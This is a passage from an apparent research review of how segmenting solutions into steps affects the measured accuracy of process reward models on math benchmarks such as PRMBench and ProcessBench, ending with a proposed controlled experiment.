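Segmentation can change measured accuracy substantially. Suppose a PRM locates 40% of errors exactly, misses another 20% by one step and accepts 80% of correct solutions. Its score, the harmonic mean of 40% and 80%, is 53.3. Merging the steps in pairs puts about half of the near misses in the right step, which raises the share of errors located exactly to 50% and the score to 61.5. That eight-point gain is larger than either gain Xiong and colleagues reported for training on self-marked steps. A PRM that already locates nearly every error would gain less from merging.

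This result holds only if the predictions stay the same. Running the PRM again with fewer boundaries removes some of its scores, which can raise or lower measured accuracy. If the PRM's only low score was at the end of line 3, removing that boundary makes it accept the faulty solution. On correct solutions, fewer boundaries usually help because they leave fewer chances for a false alarm.

When a step that contains a mistake is split in two, its original label doesn't show which half contains the mistake, so someone has to reread the text to label each half.

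### Steps in PRMBench

To build *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct PRM800K solutions and had GPT-4o introduce a particular kind of flaw into most of them, such as redundancy, a contradiction or a missing condition. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and found the changes reasonable in over 92% of those they checked. The solutions average 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them wrong, so their steps are mostly close to the short lines of PRM800K.

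PRMBench scores every step, not just the first wrong one. A PRM that accepted every step would be right about 84% of the time, so plain accuracy would be misleading. Song and colleagues instead use a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50.

Segmentation can change a PRM's F1 score even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a solution has 12 correct steps and 2 wrong ones, and a PRM flags half of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones. Its F1 for detecting wrong steps is 0.48. If the 12 correct steps are merged into 6 steps twice as long, and the 2 wrong steps are left as they are, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.56.

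One solution needs a product of sines but introduces the formula for a sum of sines. Steps 8 to 15 are all labeled wrong, including step 9, which states the formula correctly. If this detour were written as one paragraph, it would count as one wrong step instead of eight.

Song and colleagues also found that PRMs were better at detecting errors in later steps, while large proprietary models performed about equally well throughout. The PRMs may benefit from more text before the error, or later errors may be easier to detect. Splitting the same solutions into smaller steps would help separate these explanations, because it raises the error's step number without adding text.

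### Training cuts, scoring cuts and mismatches

A PRM's score can depend on the steps it learned from, the steps it has to score, and whether the two match. Testing two PRMs on both kinds of step would separate these effects:

| | Scored by line | Scored by idea |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on lines | A | B |
| Trained on ideas | C | D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the effect of the training steps. Comparing A with B does not show which steps are better for scoring, because picking the right step out of three is easier than picking it out of five. (A + D − B − C)/2 measures how much accuracy is lost when the training and scoring steps don't match. Any advantage of the easier column cancels out, as does any general advantage of one PRM over the other.

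Published comparisons usually fill only part of this table. Xiong and colleagues trained judges on two kinds of step but scored both on ProcessBench's steps, which fills one column. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the short lines of PRM800K and scored it on ProcessBench's longer steps, where it beat the next-best PRM at the time by 14 points. Human labels may explain much of that lead, but the change in step length didn't prevent a good result.

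*ToolPRM* (2025) compares an ORM, a coarser PRM and a finer PRM on function calls. Each model predicts labels at its own level of detail, so their step accuracies are not directly comparable. *ToolPRM* therefore also measures how well each model judges a whole sequence of calls. The finer PRM also did best on this measure, which is evidence for training on small steps, at least for output as clearly structured as function calls.

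### Scoring at random positions

Liu and colleagues tested for a mismatch directly with their AdaptiveStep PRMs, which learned to give scores at uncertain tokens. They compared these positions with five random positions per solution. They also tested Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM at line breaks and at random positions. Each PRM chose among 64 solutions:

| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy there | Accuracy at random positions | Change |
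|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep (Llama) | Uncertain tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% | −0.23 |
| AdaptiveStep (Mistral) | Uncertain tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% | +1.14 |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% | −0.30 |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% | −0.99 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveStep PRMs generalise well to new scoring positions, and attribute this to the variety of positions in the models' training data. Their results support the conclusion better than the explanation, because Math-Shepherd was trained on ordinary steps and still lost only 0.30 points, about as little as the Llama version of AdaptiveStep.

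The accuracies at the usual positions match the GSM8K results elsewhere in the paper. With GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the changes are 3, 15, 4 and 13 problems. If moving the scores changes the outcome on 5% of problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about eight problems. All four changes would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

The test also doesn't score the AdaptiveStep PRMs at line breaks or the other two at uncertain tokens, so it leaves out the most useful combinations and can't fill the two-by-two table. It does suggest that the exact scoring positions matter little when choosing among finished solutions to easy problems.

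### Why best-of-N can hide differences

That conclusion may not carry over to finding errors. Suppose two PRMs score the faulty pens solution, and both give it a minimum step score of 0.2, one at line 4 and the other at line 5. If the minimum is used as the solution's score, both PRMs score it the same, but only the first has located the mistake. Better boundaries should mainly improve localisation, and best-of-N accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement unless it also changes which solution is selected.

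On many problems, the PRM's choice cannot change the result. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem, and for about a quarter of the problems, averaged over seven test sets, none of the eight was right. On GSM8K, four PRMs trained on different data scored between 96.9% and 97.0%, close to the 98.1% possible with perfect choices. Over all seven sets, the four PRMs scored within 1.6 points of each other, while their ProcessBench scores differed by up to 27.6 points.

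Best-of-N also counts a solution with a right answer as a success even if its reasoning is wrong. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer contain an error, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K. A PRM can lose measured accuracy by correctly giving such a solution a low score. Earlier step boundaries also matter little for PRMs that usually give the final step the lowest score.

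Song and colleagues tested seven PRMs with both best-of-8 and PRMBench. The standard deviation between PRMs was 0.81 points in best-of-8 and 6.40 on PRMBench, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than random guessing, while a Qwen PRM scored 65.5. In best-of-8, Math-Shepherd beat the same Qwen PRM by 74.3% to 73.4%.

A wider spread doesn't always mean a better test. Results on PRMBench and ProcessBench, like those on DeltaBench, depend on a threshold, which best-of-N doesn't need. The right test also depends on how the PRM will be used. Gan and colleagues' PRM beat an established Qwen PRM in beam search, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall score on ProcessBench. A test of segmentation should therefore report both kinds of result.

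### A controlled comparison

A search found no studies that re-score the same solutions after merging or splitting their steps. The closest match is *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for shorter reasoning. It had Claude Haiku 4.5 annotate the same 128 solutions at 14 different target numbers of steps, then ran short training runs at several of those targets. The reported accuracies range from 44.3% to 50.0%. With about 500 validation problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain most of that range. The design keeps the text fixed and varies the step boundaries, as a good test should, but it measures the policy model's accuracy rather than a PRM's ability to find errors.

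Other experiments change something else along with the cut. Hu and colleagues added merged steps to the original training data instead of replacing it, and Li and colleagues varied the step length in reinforcement learning without a PRM. A cleaner experiment could work as follows:

1. **Fix the text.** Collect solutions from several policy models and never change their wording or layout.
2. **Cut the same text in several ways.** Use line breaks, blank lines, meaning and uncertain tokens, plus random boundaries as a control. Also make versions with equal numbers of steps, so that the position of the boundaries can be tested separately from their number.
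3. **Mark errors in the text itself.** Experts mark the exact words where the first error occurs, such as "91" in the pens solution. Every cut then gets its first-error position automatically.
4. **Fix the labelling budget.** With 64 rollouts per solution, four boundaries get 16 each and sixteen boundaries get 4 each.
5. **Train identical PRMs.** Each starts from the same base model, processes the same number of tokens and gives every solution equal weight in the loss.
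6. **Score every PRM on every cut.** Report best-of-N accuracy, first-error scores and the distance in tokens between the predicted and the marked error.

The fixed budget in the fourth point shows which segmentation gives the best PRM for that budget, but it also makes labels noisier for finer segmentations. A second version of the test, with 16 rollouts at every boundary, would show which segmentation is better when label quality is equal. Both versions should use average success as the label, because the any-success rule becomes more lenient as the number of rollouts grows.

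Counting training tokens matters most for PRMs that write an analysis of each step. These PRMs process the problem and the earlier text again for every step, so splitting the same solutions into smaller steps gives them far more training text. Each PRM also needs its own threshold for each segmentation, chosen on separate solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose the thresholds for the Skywork PRMs on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and applied them to the harder parts too, where the scores may have a different distribution.

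Each segmentation needs several training runs because the expected effects are small. Suppose retraining a PRM with a different random seed shifts its score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. With five runs per segmentation, the standard error falls to 0.95 points. Comparing five segmentations would then take 25 training runs for each version of the experiment, though runs with the same segmentation could share one set of labels.

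The random boundaries may be the most informative part of the test. If they do as well as the same number of boundaries placed at the ends of thoughts, the number of steps matters more than their meaning. If they do worse, the extra work of dividing steps by meaning is easier to justify.

Researchers could run a first version without any training by taking existing PRMs' predictions on ProcessBench, merging the steps in pairs or threes, and recalculating the scores from the existing labels. This would show how many errors each PRM locates only a step or two away from the labeled step, and whether the ranking of PRMs changes with the segmentation.
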